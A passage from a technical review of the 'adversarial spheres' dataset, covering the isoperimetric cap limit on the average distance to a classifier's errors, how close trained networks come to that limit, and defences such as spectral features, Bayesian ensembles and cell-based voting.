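A model can be very accurate even if many of its coefficients are zero, so that those directions have no effect on its output. Gilmer and colleagues consider a model that adds up the squares of only the first k coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. The total averages k/n on the inner sphere and 1.69k/n on the outer. In high dimensions, the total varies so little from point to point that the values for the two spheres hardly overlap, even when k is well below n.

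They report that for n = 2,000 such a model can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. But their formula gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for these numbers, with the best threshold. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ requires either about 3,000 dimensions or a model that ignores only about half of the 2,000 coordinates. Their conclusion still holds, since an error rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ would also go unnoticed in any ordinary test. At n = 500, a model that ignored 62% of the coordinates would misclassify about one point in a thousand.

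Such a model labels a point on the outer sphere "inner" if all the point's length is in the ignored coordinates, because the model then computes a total of zero. Typical points are also close to errors. With n = 2,000 and 62% of the coordinates ignored, a typical inner point needs to move only about 0.10 along its sphere to be misclassified, by transferring some of its length from the ignored coordinates to the others.

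Trained networks can behave in the same way when they are too small. A quadratic network with h hidden units can respond to at most h independent directions, so it needs at least n units to classify every point correctly in n dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained one with 1,000 units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. At least half of its coefficients had to be zero, so it was bound to make errors on the outer sphere. Yet its estimated error rate was 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. The imbalance suggests that its threshold was slightly too high. By the same estimate, a network that weighted its 1,000 directions equally and had the best threshold would have an error rate near 10⁻¹⁵ on both spheres. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a network may have to be significantly larger to make no errors than to make very few. This one would need twice as many hidden units, but testing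 it on random points would not reveal the shortage.

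## The limit that the sphere's geometry sets on distance to an error

In each of these models a typical point lies close to an error even though the error rate is tiny, and this is hard to avoid on a high-dimensional sphere. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves an upper limit on the average distance to an error, d(E), that depends only on the error rate μ(E) and the dimension n. The limit therefore holds for every classifier that makes errors, whatever its design or training.

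Their Theorem 5.1 concerns the inner sphere. Let p = 1 − μ(E) be the classifier's accuracy there, with p at least 0.5 and less than 1. Then

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n).

The O means "at most some constant times". A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 for an accuracy of 99%. For small error rates, the proof gives a constant very close to 1. The formula fails at exactly p = 0.5, where it gives a limit of zero even though errors that fill one hemisphere are on average 0.4/√n away. This doesn't matter for accurate classifiers.

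The proof finds the shape of error set that is farthest from typical points, locates its edge, and averages the distance to that edge.

### Why a cap is the farthest error set

A spherical cap is the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut. By the isoperimetric inequality, among all subsets of the sphere with the same measure μ, a cap has the smallest measure of points within any given distance of it. If E_r is the set of points within distance r of E, and C is a cap with the same measure as E, then μ(E_r) ≥ μ(C_r) for every r.

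*An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) credits the discovery to the French mathematician Paul Lévy. Gilmer and colleagues rely on *The Dimension of Almost Spherical Sections of Convex Bodies* (Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman, 1977). Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman believed that Erhard Schmidt had given the first general proof, and they added a simpler one.

The inequality is about neighbourhoods, and Theorem 5.1 is about an average, so one more step is needed. The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral, over all r, of the probability that the quantity exceeds r. No two points of the sphere are more than 2 apart, so

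d(E) = ∫₀² [1 − μ(E_r)] dr.

Replacing E with the cap C never increases μ(E_r) at any r, so it never decreases the integral. Hence d(E) ≤ d(C). Figiel and colleagues measure distance by angle, while Gilmer and colleagues measure it in a straight line. The same caps are extremal for both distances because the straight-line distance, 2·sin(angle/2), increases with the angle.

A cap expands as slowly as any set of its measure can, because no set of that measure has a smaller boundary. When a set expands by a tiny distance, it gains roughly that distance times the size of its boundary. An expanded cap is still a cap, so it keeps expanding as slowly as possible. An error set with a ragged edge, or one in several pieces, has more boundary and covers more of the sphere at each step.

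To prove the inequality, Figiel and colleagues reshape an arbitrary set into a cap without changing its measure. They choose two opposite points as poles and divide the sphere into parallels, like lines of latitude. Each parallel is itself a sphere with one dimension fewer. On every parallel, they replace the part of the set that lies there with a cap of equal measure, centred on one chosen meridian. This rearrangement cannot enlarge any neighbourhood of the set, because the theorem already holds in one dimension fewer. If the set is not yet a cap, a finite number of rearrangements makes it fit into a smaller cap. Figiel and colleagues also show that, among the sets with the original measure and neighbourhoods no larger than the original ones, there is one whose enclosing cap is as small as possible. Since no rearrangement can shrink that enclosing cap, the set must itself be a cap.

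### From the error rate to the average distance

We can now assume that the errors form a cap around the north pole, containing every point whose height above the equator exceeds some value t. The height of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The cap has measure μ(E) if

t = α/√n, with α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)).

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same height for a cap cut from a solid ball. This is expected because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

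The nearest point of the cap to a correctly classified point x is due north of x, on the cap's edge. If x has height s and the edge has height t, the straight-line distance between them is exactly (t − s)/cos(m), where m is the average of their latitudes. For a 1% cap in 500 dimensions, the edge is at about 6 degrees north and nearly all points lie within 8 degrees of the equator, so cos(m) is close to 1 and the distance is within 1% of t − s. Points inside the cap are at distance zero.

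Writing the height of x as Z/√n, where Z is a standard normal number, gives

d(C) ≈ (mean of max(α − Z, 0))/√n.

The mean is the integral of (α − z)φ(z) over all z below α, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The α term contributes αΦ(α). The integral of zφ(z) over the same range is −φ(α), so subtracting it adds φ(α). The result is

d(C) ≈ (αΦ(α) + φ(α))/√n.

For small error rates this is almost the same as α/√n, because the numerator exceeds α by less than μ(E)/α. At an error rate of 1%, α is about 2.33 and the difference is less than 0.005. Under this approximation, the average distance equals the height of the cap's edge, as expected when typical points lie near the equator.

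The proof sketch in the paper's appendix contains two mistakes. It multiplies t − s by √2, which is correct for the distance from the equator to the pole but far too large for a cap whose edge is near the equator. It also writes α as Φ⁻¹(μ(E)), which is negative for any error rate below 50%. Neither mistake affects the theorem. The formula in the main text is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, without the √2, and Gilmer and colleagues checked it by measuring the average distance from a million random points to caps.

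### The limit in numbers

The table gives the cap limit, the largest average distance to an error that a classifier can have at a given error rate.

| Error rate μ(E) | α | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.060 |

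These values use the normal approximation, which is least accurate for very small error rates in few dimensions. It overstates the bottom entry for n = 100 by about 4%. On the outer sphere, every distance is 1.3 times as large.

On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down only to height 0.98, and the average distance to it is 1.19. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface reaches down to height 0.104, and almost all the rest of the sphere lies just below that height.

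The isoperimetric inequality also limits how many points can be far from an error. If errors cover 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, however they are arranged, at least 46% of the sphere's points are within 0.1 of an error and at least 98% are within 0.2.

The limit on the average distance to an error rises slowly as the error rate falls. At n = 500, doubling the limit from its value at a 1% error rate means doubling α to about 4.66, which requires an error rate near 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, or about 6,000 times fewer errors. Going from one error in a million to one in a billion raises the limit by only about a quarter.

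The ideal boundary, halfway between the two spheres, lies 0.15 from every point of the inner sphere. At n = 500, if a classifier misclassifies more than about 0.04% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it must be less than 0.15.

### The error rate needed as the dimension grows

At a fixed error rate, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To keep the average distance constant as n grows, a classifier must therefore make fewer and fewer errors. The following error rates allow an average distance of 0.1:

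| Dimension n | Largest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The required error rate falls exponentially with n. A short argument proves this without the normal approximation, if we use the median distance instead of the mean. Ball shows that if a set covers half of the sphere, all but a share e^(−nr²/2) of the sphere lies within r of it. Suppose half of all points are farther than r from any error, and let A be the set of those points. Then no error lies within r of A. The errors must fit into the small share of the sphere that remains, so

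μ(E) ≤ e^(−nr²/2).

For r = 0.1 and n = 10,000 this gives 2 × 10⁻²², which is somewhat looser than the value in the table.

This argument also supplies a step missing from some later accounts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, restates the limit of Gilmer and colleagues and supports it with a theorem about sets that cover at least half of the sphere, but no useful classifier has an error set that large. Applying the theorem to the points far from any error, as above, extends the result to small error sets. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also applies the theorem to a large set, all the points outside a given class, to show that most points in the class are close to a point outside it.

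An exponentially small error rate is also enough to allow an average distance to an error that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. Ball also states, without proof, that a cap containing all points within r of its centre has measure at least ½(r/2)^(n−1). For r = 1 this bound is 2⁻ⁿ, and the edge of the cap is 30 degrees above the equator, about 0.52 from a typical point. So if the errors form a cap, an error rate of 2⁻ⁿ allows an average distance of at least about 0.5 in any high dimension.

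Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, use the same cap argument but reach a much stricter limit. To compare their method with the best classifier that has a given error rate, they estimated that expanding a cap by r multiplies its measure by about (1 + r)ⁿ, which would make the largest achievable distance shrink like 1/n. This estimate is far too high for ordinary error rates. With n = 500 and r = 0.05, the factor is nearly 40 billion, but a 1% cap grows to about 11% of the sphere. A cap grows as fast as they assume only if its edge is within about 45 degrees of the pole, and such a cap covers less than 10⁻⁷⁵ of a sphere in 500 dimensions. Their comparison therefore makes the best possible classifier look less robust than it is.

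### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets no limit for a classifier that makes no errors, such as the one with its boundary at radius 1.15. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe similar theorems for other spaces in which most of the probability lies close to any sizeable set, as does *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). These theorems also assume that the classifier makes some errors.

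The theorem also does not explain why training leaves errors. The cap limit applies to the quadratic network trained on a million fixed points but not to the one trained on unlimited data, and the proof does not explain this difference. Gilmer and colleagues say the theorem reduces the question of why errors are close to most of the data to the question of why there are any errors.

The limit applies to the average distance, so individual points can be much farther from an error. If the errors form a cap covering 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions, the point opposite the cap's center is about 1.49 from the nearest error. Points that far away are very rare, since only about 1.6% of the sphere is more than 0.2 from the cap.

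The theorem gives no minimum distance, so a low error rate makes a large average distance to an error possible but does not guarantee it. For example, errors that cover 1% of the sphere can be scattered so finely that the average distance is almost zero.

### Whether robustness requires fewer errors

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the only way to make adversarial examples less frequent on the spheres is to reduce the error rate. The theorem proves this for a classifier whose errors already form a cap, because no rearrangement of those errors at the same error rate can move them farther from typical points.

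For other classifiers it does not follow from the theorem alone, because the errors may be badly arranged. Consider three ways to distribute an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions:

- In a single cap, the errors are 0.104 from a random point on average.
- In two equal caps at opposite poles, they are 0.080 away.
- In a thousand equal caps around random directions, they are about 0.046 away.

A classifier whose errors form a thousand caps could more than double its average distance to an error while keeping the same error rate. The quadratic network's average distance is always below the maximum for its error rate. The network squares its hidden units, so it gives x and −x the same score, and its errors on a sphere come in opposite pairs that cannot form a single small cap. In the example with half its coefficients at 0.5 and half at 1.1, the average distance to an error is 0.36, compared with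 about 0.52 for a single cap of the same measure.

The conclusion therefore depends on both the proof and Gilmer and colleagues' measurement that trained networks are already close to the cap limit. A defence that only rearranged such a network's errors could increase the distance to an error only slightly, and a substantial increase would require far fewer errors.

### Whether adversarial errors are a special class

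They also conclude that adversarial examples are not a special kind of error. For any reasonably accurate model, they argue, most errors are adversarial relative to some data point, because a small change would turn a typical misclassified point into a correctly classified one. They infer there is "no hope" of finding a characteristic that reveals an adversarial example as the result of tampering.

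The claim about closeness follows from the same inequality, applied this time to the correctly classified points. These cover most of the sphere, so their neighbourhoods grow at least as fast as those of a cap of the same measure. The share of errors that lie farther than r from every correctly classified point is at most

[1 − Φ(α + r√n)]/μ(E).

For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this means that at least half of errors are within about 0.011 of a correctly classified point, and about 97% are within 0.05. An error found in a random test is thus much closer to the correct region than a typical correct point is to an error. Closeness to a correctly classified input therefore cannot distinguish the errors that an attacker finds from other errors.

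The inference about tampering is weaker, since errors can share this property and still differ in others. Whether an attack's errors differ from random ones depends on how the attack searches. Suppose again that the errors form a 1% cap. An attack that stops at the first error ends on the cap's edge, at height 0.104. Random errors are also concentrated near the edge, on average only about 0.015 higher, so the two kinds are hard to tell apart. But an attack that looks for the worst error may continue to the pole, at height 1. Fewer than one random error in a thousand is higher than 0.2, so anyone who knew the cap's direction could easily recognise an error found at the pole as the result of an attack.

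If a model misclassifies only one random point in a billion, a misclassified input is far more likely to come from a deliberate search than from chance, unless such searches are even rarer than chance errors. Identifying a misclassified input requires some independent way to know that the model is wrong. With photographs that may take a person or a better classifier, but on the spheres it only takes measuring the point's distance from the origin.

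## How close trained networks come to the limit

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error, so a trained network's average could be much smaller. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on spheres in 500 dimensions and compared each one's average distance with the cap limit for its error rate. Every network they could measure was close to the limit. But the comparison leaves out networks with very few errors, and at least one of those has an average distance clearly below the limit.

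### The 60-model comparison

Gilmer and colleagues trained three network designs. The small ReLU network, from the main experiment, had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The large ReLU network had eight hidden layers of 2,000 units and more than 29 million parameters. The quadratic network had 1,000 hidden units. They trained each design on fixed sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points and on an unlimited supply of new points, with four runs for each combination.

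"Adversarial Spheres" reports measurements of the networks at several stages of training, always on the inner sphere. The error rate μ(E) is the share of a million random points that the network misclassified. The average distance d(E) is the mean distance from 100 random points to the errors that the manifold attack found when started from them, using up to 1,000 steps of size 0.001.

The average distances followed the cap limit closely for all three network designs and all five training-set sizes. For these networks, this rules out the fine scatter of errors that Szegedy and colleagues guessed at, which would put errors much closer to typical points. It also supports the geometric hypothesis, because networks with very different designs but equal error rates had errors at about the same distance from a typical point.

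### Why a few networks appear beyond the limit

A few networks appear slightly beyond the limit, although the theorem rules this out. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimates of error rate and average distance, and the likely size of the noise fits that explanation. If a network's errors form a cap, the distances from individual points have a standard deviation of about 0.045, so an average over 100 points has a standard error of about 0.0045. That is about 4% of the limit at an error rate of 1%. Noise would make a network exactly at the limit appear beyond it about half the time.

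Noise in the error rate matters less, except at the lowest rates. If a network misclassifies ten of a million points, its estimated error rate is uncertain by about a third, but this changes the limit by less than 2%. If it misclassifies only one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the limit from 0.24 to 0.20.

Chance also affects which of the most accurate networks appear in the plot. A network with a true error rate of one in 10 million has about a 10% chance of misclassifying at least one of a million points. If it does, its plotted error rate is at least one in a million. The limit there is at most 0.21, compared with 0.23 at the true rate, so the network looks closer to the limit than it is.

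The search for errors can only overstate distances, so it can place a network above the line or make a network that falls short of the limit appear to reach it.

The line is slightly too low for poor classifiers because it plots Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n, which leaves out a small part of the average distance to a cap. At an error rate of 10%, the line is at 0.057 and the actual limit is 0.059, but at 30% they are 0.023 and 0.032. Gilmer and colleagues also plotted the distances they measured to actual caps as a second curve, which does not have this problem.

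### Networks too accurate for the plot

A network that misclassifies none of the million random points has no measurable error rate and does not appear on the plot, so the comparison stops at an error rate of about one in a million. In the first version of the paper, which used 100,000 points, it stopped at about one in 100,000. Networks trained on 10,000 or more points eventually became too accurate to plot. The agreement with the limit therefore holds for networks that were only partly trained or had little training data.

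The ReLU network from the main experiment is too accurate to plot, but its results still bound how close it can be to the limit. The average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18. If the true error rate is 10⁻⁷, the cap limit is 0.23, and the measured distance is 78% of the limit. If the rate is lower, the gap is wider. At 10⁻⁹, the limit is 0.27. At 3 × 10⁻⁷, about the highest rate compatible with the random test, the limit is 0.22, which is still above the measured distance.

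The gap looks much larger when measured by error rate. A single cap at an average distance of 0.18 covers about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. If the network's errors formed such a cap, the test on 10 million points of the inner sphere would have produced about 270 errors, but it produced none. A better search could not close this gap, because finding nearer errors would reduce the average distance and widen the gap.

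Gilmer and colleagues also report that the loss kept falling during training while the average distance stayed near 0.18. If the error rate was also falling, the network was moving away from the limit.

For quadratic networks with known coefficients, both quantities can be calculated. The table places three earlier examples beside the main ReLU network.

| Model | n | Error rate, inner sphere | Average distance to an error | Cap limit |
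|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main ReLU network | 500 | below 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18 | above 0.22 |
| One coefficient of 5, the rest 0.75 | 500 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Half the coefficients 0.5, half 1.1 | 500 | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 62% of the coordinates ignored | 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The last two models reach only about 70% of the limit. A point's distance from a cap depends on its position along one direction, and that position has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In these two models, the distance to an error depends instead on how the point's length is divided between two large groups of coordinates. Expressed as an angle, this division has a standard deviation of only about 1/√(2n), so at the same error rate the errors are about 71% as far away.

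Quadratic networks must fall short of the limit at measurable error rates too, because whenever they misclassify a point, they also misclassify the opposite point. Even if the errors form two equal caps at opposite poles, about the best arrangement at low error rates, the average distance to the nearest error is 24% below the limit at an error rate of 1% and 14% below at one in a million. Gilmer and colleagues describe the quadratic networks as close to the limit, so "close" must include shortfalls of that size, unless the search overstated the distances.

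This weakens the conclusion that robustness on the spheres requires fewer errors, at least for very accurate networks. If the main ReLU network's errors were rearranged into a cap, the average distance would rise from 0.18 to at least 0.22 with no change in the error rate. A network already at the limit would have to reduce its error rate by a factor of about 90 to get the same increase.

### What closeness to the limit implies about the errors

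Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the decision boundaries of these networks are "all well behaved" given how many errors they make. They find it especially interesting that the ReLU networks behave like the quadratic network despite being much more complicated. Their intuition for the quadratic network is that its errors on the inner sphere form one connected region if two or more coefficients exceed 1.

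Whether the errors are connected does not reliably predict how far they are from a typical point. With a single bad coefficient, the errors form two separate caps, which are 0.18 from a typical point at an error rate of one in a million. With half the coefficients too high by the same amount, the errors are connected but closer, at 0.15 for the same error rate.

The average distance to an error can be close to the limit even if the errors don't form a cap. For example, if a network's errors filled a cap covering 1% of the sphere, the cap's edge would be at height 0.104. If the network then classified everything above height 0.15 correctly, the remaining errors would form a thin belt between about 6 and 9 degrees north. The average distance would hardly change, because the nearest error to a typical point is on the edge at height 0.104 in both cases. The error rate would fall only to 0.96%,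 since so little of the sphere is higher than 0.15. The belt's average distance would be within 1% of the limit, a difference too small to detect from 100 starting points.

The belt still differs from the cap only by a set of small measure. Mathematicians have proved that nearly optimal sets must resemble optimal ones in this sense. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) proves this for normally distributed data, where the optimal sets are half-spaces instead of caps. A set whose boundary is almost as small as its measure allows must be close to a half-space, however many dimensions there are.

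*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) applies the idea to classifiers, but only for two normally distributed classes in one dimension. The robust error is the probability that a data point has a misclassified point within a given distance. The theorem covers classifiers whose decision regions are unions of intervals. If those regions differ from half-lines, the robust error exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error rate by at least a constant times the square of the difference. Because the difference is squared, a classifier can be very close to optimal and still have regions that differ noticeably from half-lines.

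Results of this kind provide little information about the spheres, even apart from the different setting, because they measure the difference between two sets as a share of all the data, and the error sets of accurate networks are tiny. Two error sets that each cover a ten-thousandth of the sphere differ by at most two ten-thousandths of it, even if they share no points.

One slice through the main ReLU network's input space gives direct evidence that its errors do not form a single cap, at least on the outer sphere. The slice contained a whole circle of errors centred on the origin, which includes pairs of opposite points. No cap smaller than a hemisphere can contain both points of such a pair.

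The similarity between the three designs is therefore a similarity of averages. Their errors could still have different shapes.

### Later work with the dataset

The comparison is based on one group's networks, one pair of radii and one attack, and no later work appears to have repeated it with different ones. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wrote that the assumptions behind geometric theories of adversarial examples "are rarely examined empirically". They cite the spheres paper in their review of earlier work but mention no replication.

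*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) comes closest to varying the radii and the attack. It treats the gap between the spheres as a variable, trains networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, and searches for errors with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. But its results cannot be measured against the cap limit, because it compares two methods of robust training by the share of points that have an error within a fixed distance, and its searches can leave the sphere.

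Other researchers used the spheres to study different questions. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) trained a quadratic network with 90 hidden units on spheres of radii 0.8 and 1.0 in 100 dimensions. Such a network ignores at least ten directions, so an attacker can move an inner point along them all the way to the outer sphere without changing the network's answer. The manifold attack instead searches for small changes that cause an error. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) studied whether infinitely wide networks misclassify the training points after each is moved radially to the other sphere and its label is switched. Głuch and Urbanke did compare a classifier with the cap limit, but by calculation, without training a network.

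Two other papers reproduced the two-layer ReLU network, but only on circles, so their results don't show the effect of high dimensions. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) removed two opposite quadrants from the training data and compared the boundaries of networks with ordinary and 1-bit weights. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained the network on 500 points with and without batch normalisation, then added random noise to 20,000 test points. The network with batch normalisation classified 94.8% of the noisy points correctly, compared with 96.1% for the network without it and about 98% for the ideal boundary.

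The main ReLU network in 500 dimensions also used batch normalisation. The experiment on circles does not show whether leaving it out would increase the distance to that network's errors, bringing that distance closer to the cap limit.

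## Methods that remove or detect the errors

The cap limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and the quadratic network made none when trained with unlimited data. Other researchers have used the spheres to test more general remedies: features computed from distances, averages over many models, votes among nearby data points, and training on perturbed points. Some remove errors, while others only make the classifier less confident in its wrong answers.

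### Features from a graph of distances

In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan, Zhang and Valiant proved that a classifier built from the distances between points makes almost no errors on the spheres if the dimension is high enough. This holds even after an attacker has moved each point slightly. The method starts with N random training points on each sphere. In high dimensions, the distances between them take almost exactly three values, which for R = 1.3 are:

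- √2 ≈ 1.41 between two inner points
- √(1 + R²) ≈ 1.64 between an inner and an outer point
- R√2 ≈ 1.84 between two outer points.

The method joins two points if they are at most √2 + 2ε apart, where ε = (R − 1)/8 is also the farthest the attacker may move a point. For R = 1.3, ε is 0.0375 and the threshold is 1.489. In a high enough dimension, this joins all the inner points to each other, forming a clique, and leaves every outer point isolated.

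To classify a new point, the method adds it to the graph. A new inner point joins the clique, and a new outer point stays isolated. An attacker who moves the new point by ε changes its distance to each other point by at most ε. The proof shows that distances between inner points are very likely to be at most √2 + ε ≈ 1.452, and all other distances to be more than √2 + 3ε ≈ 1.527. The attacker therefore can't move any distance across the threshold.

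The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian encode this structure as features. The Laplacian L is a matrix with each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every joined pair. For a list v of values, one per point, vᵀLv is the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all joined pairs. This sum is zero exactly when v is constant on each connected piece of the graph, so the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero describe the pieces. The training graph has N + 1 pieces, the clique and N isolated points, and therefore N + 1 such eigenvectors.

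For a new point, the method extends each of these eigenvectors with a zero and projects it onto the corresponding eigenvectors of the enlarged graph. The projection replaces each value with the average over its piece of the graph. If a list has a 1 for every inner training point and a 0 for every outer one, the projection gives a new inner point the value N/(N + 1), because its piece also contains N training points with the value 1. A new outer point keeps the value 0. A linear classifier trained on such features can easily separate inner points from outer ones.

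By their Theorem 5, with probability at least 1 − N²e^(−Ω(n)) over the choice of training points, the features have one value on the inner sphere and another on the outer sphere, except on a share γ = Ne^(−Ω(n)) of each. Here Ω(n) means "at least some constant times n". Outside that share, no move of length ε changes the features, whether along the sphere or off it. The factor N² comes from the number of pairs of training points, and N from the number of distances to a new point.

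The theorem is consistent with the cap limit because γ falls exponentially with n for any fixed N. In 10,000 dimensions, an average distance of 0.0375 requires an error rate below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ on the inner sphere. With 100 training points on each sphere in that dimension, only about 4 in a million new inner points do not meet the proof's conditions.

The theorem is of little use at n = 500, because the three distances vary too much. More than a tenth of inner pairs are farther apart than 1.452. With 100 training points on each sphere, all the inner pairs are likely to meet the condition only above about 7,000 dimensions. Missing links between inner points do little harm, since the inner points still form one connected piece, but wrong links cause errors. At n = 500, moving the outer points by 0.0375 could link about 9% of them to one of the 100 inner training points, and the features would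 then place them on the inner sphere. A threshold of √2 would work better in this dimension. It would link only half the inner pairs, which is still plenty to connect the inner points, and would reduce the share of outer points that could be wrongly linked from about 9% to about 1 in 50,000.

Garg and colleagues tested their features on MNIST digits, but for the spheres they offer only the proof. They also note that calculating all the pairwise distances and the eigenvectors takes a lot of computation.

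The method succeeds partly because it uses distances that nearly determine a point's length, the quantity that defines the task. A point of length ρ typically lies about √(ρ² + 1) from an inner training point, so the threshold of 1.489 corresponds to a length of about 1.10. Using distances is not enough by itself. A nearest-neighbour classifier also uses them, but it fails on the outer sphere because the nearest training point is usually an inner one.

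### Averaging over many models that fit the data

Bekasov and Murray asked whether a classifier could at least assign low confidence to its errors. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates into a probability. The model's boundary is an ellipsoid whose axes must line up with the coordinate axes, so the model has only 500 weights to learn, compared with the 125,250 numbers that describe the quadratic network's boundary.

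With a large training set, the attack found no adversarial examples for this model. When trained on 1,000 points, the model still made no errors on 100,000 random test points, but the attack found points on the spheres that the model misclassified with more than 99% confidence. Many different sets of weights classify the 1,000 training points perfectly, and ordinary training produces only one of them.

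A Bayesian method averages the predictions of all possible settings of a model's weights. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and updates it to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data better. Each setting's prediction counts in proportion to its posterior probability. The average is confident where the data determine the answer, because the models agree. If the data leave the answer open, the models can disagree, which moves the average towards 50%.

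The exact average is too hard to compute, so Bekasov and Murray compared several approximations:

- **Single best fit.** This uses only the most probable set of weights.
- **Bootstrap ensemble.** This refits the model to random resamples of the training set and averages the predictions.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).** This draws sets of weights from the posterior by a random walk designed to visit each region in proportion to its probability.
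- **Laplace approximation.** This replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there.
- **Variational inference.** This searches a family of simple distributions, here normal ones, for the best overall match to the posterior.

Each ensemble contained 1,000 models. The table gives the average probability assigned to the correct class on ordinary test points, and the probability assigned to the wrong class at the worst point the attack found. If the second number is below 0.5, the model classifies even that point correctly.

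| Method | Correct class, ordinary points | Wrong class, worst point found |
|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| MCMC with a symmetry prior | 1.000 | 0.341 |

The bootstrap ensemble hardly helped. Its models come from the same fitting procedure and tend to make the same mistakes. When Bekasov and Murray tested a second bootstrap ensemble on the worst points for the first, it assigned the wrong class a probability of 0.957. A second set of MCMC samples assigned the wrong class a probability of only 0.205 at the worst points for the first set. An attack on MCMC therefore depends largely on the particular samples, and an attacker who cannot see them would do much worse.

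The Laplace approximation failed in the opposite way, giving an averaged model whose predictions were uncertain everywhere. Many steep boundaries fit the data equally well, so the posterior is nearly flat around its peak, and matching the curvature there produces a distribution that is far too wide. Variational inference came close to MCMC even though it ruled out the large weights typical of the true posterior. A more flexible version, with separate distributions for the direction and overall size of the weights, matched the posterior better but did worse against the attack, at 0.678.

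The best result came from changing the prior, which had originally centred every weight on zero. The ideal boundary is a sphere, so the ideal weights are all equal. Bekasov and Murray therefore assumed that the weights scatter around a common mean, and inferred that mean from the data. With the new prior, the model was fully confident on ordinary points and gave the correct label a probability of about 66% even at the worst point found.

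Bekasov and Murray distinguish detecting an error from fixing it. The standard MCMC model still misclassifies its worst point, but with so little confidence that a user could reject the answer. A rule that rejects every answer with less than 60% confidence would catch this error. Because the model's average confidence is 0.976, the rule would reject at most 6% of ordinary points. The same rule would reject nearly every answer from the Laplace approximation. Only the symmetry prior corrected the errors while keeping full confidence elsewhere, though this result relies on a search that might have missed a worse point.

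### Votes within small cells

Głuch and Urbanke turn an accurate classifier into a provably robust one without using its internal details. Their method randomly divides the space into small cells. To classify a point, it finds the point's cell, applies the original classifier to data points from that cell and returns the majority label.

The spheres are 0.3 apart, so the cells must be less than 0.3 across to ensure that each contains data from only one sphere. The majority vote in a cell gives the wrong label only if the original classifier is wrong on at least half of the cell's data, so the new error rate is at most twice the original. The new classifier gives the same answer throughout a cell, so a small move can change its answer only if the point is close to the cell's edge.

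Głuch and Urbanke reduce the number of points near an edge by carving the cells out of balls. They choose a set of centres spread over the data, a random order for the centres and one random radius for all the balls. Following that order, they assign to each centre every point within the radius that is not already assigned. They prove that the probability that an edge passes within distance t of a given point is at most a constant times nt.

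They calculated what the method guarantees on the spheres but did not run it there. Suppose the original classifier has an error rate of 0.1%, and at most 1% of points may have an error within a distance t. With the constants in the proof, the guarantee at n = 500 holds only for t up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A classifier with the same error rate whose errors formed a cap on each sphere would reach t of about 0.034, and the ideal boundary reaches 0.15. The constants could probably be tightened, but this would not change how the guarantee depends on the dimension.

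The method guarantees a distance that shrinks like 1/n, while the best classifier with the same error rate achieves one that shrinks like 1/√n, so the method falls short by a factor that grows like √n. Głuch and Urbanke find a factor that does not depend on n because their comparison uses their overestimate of how fast a cap grows. They do obtain a guarantee that shrinks like 1/√n against a weaker attacker, who knows the original classifier and the method but not the random cells.

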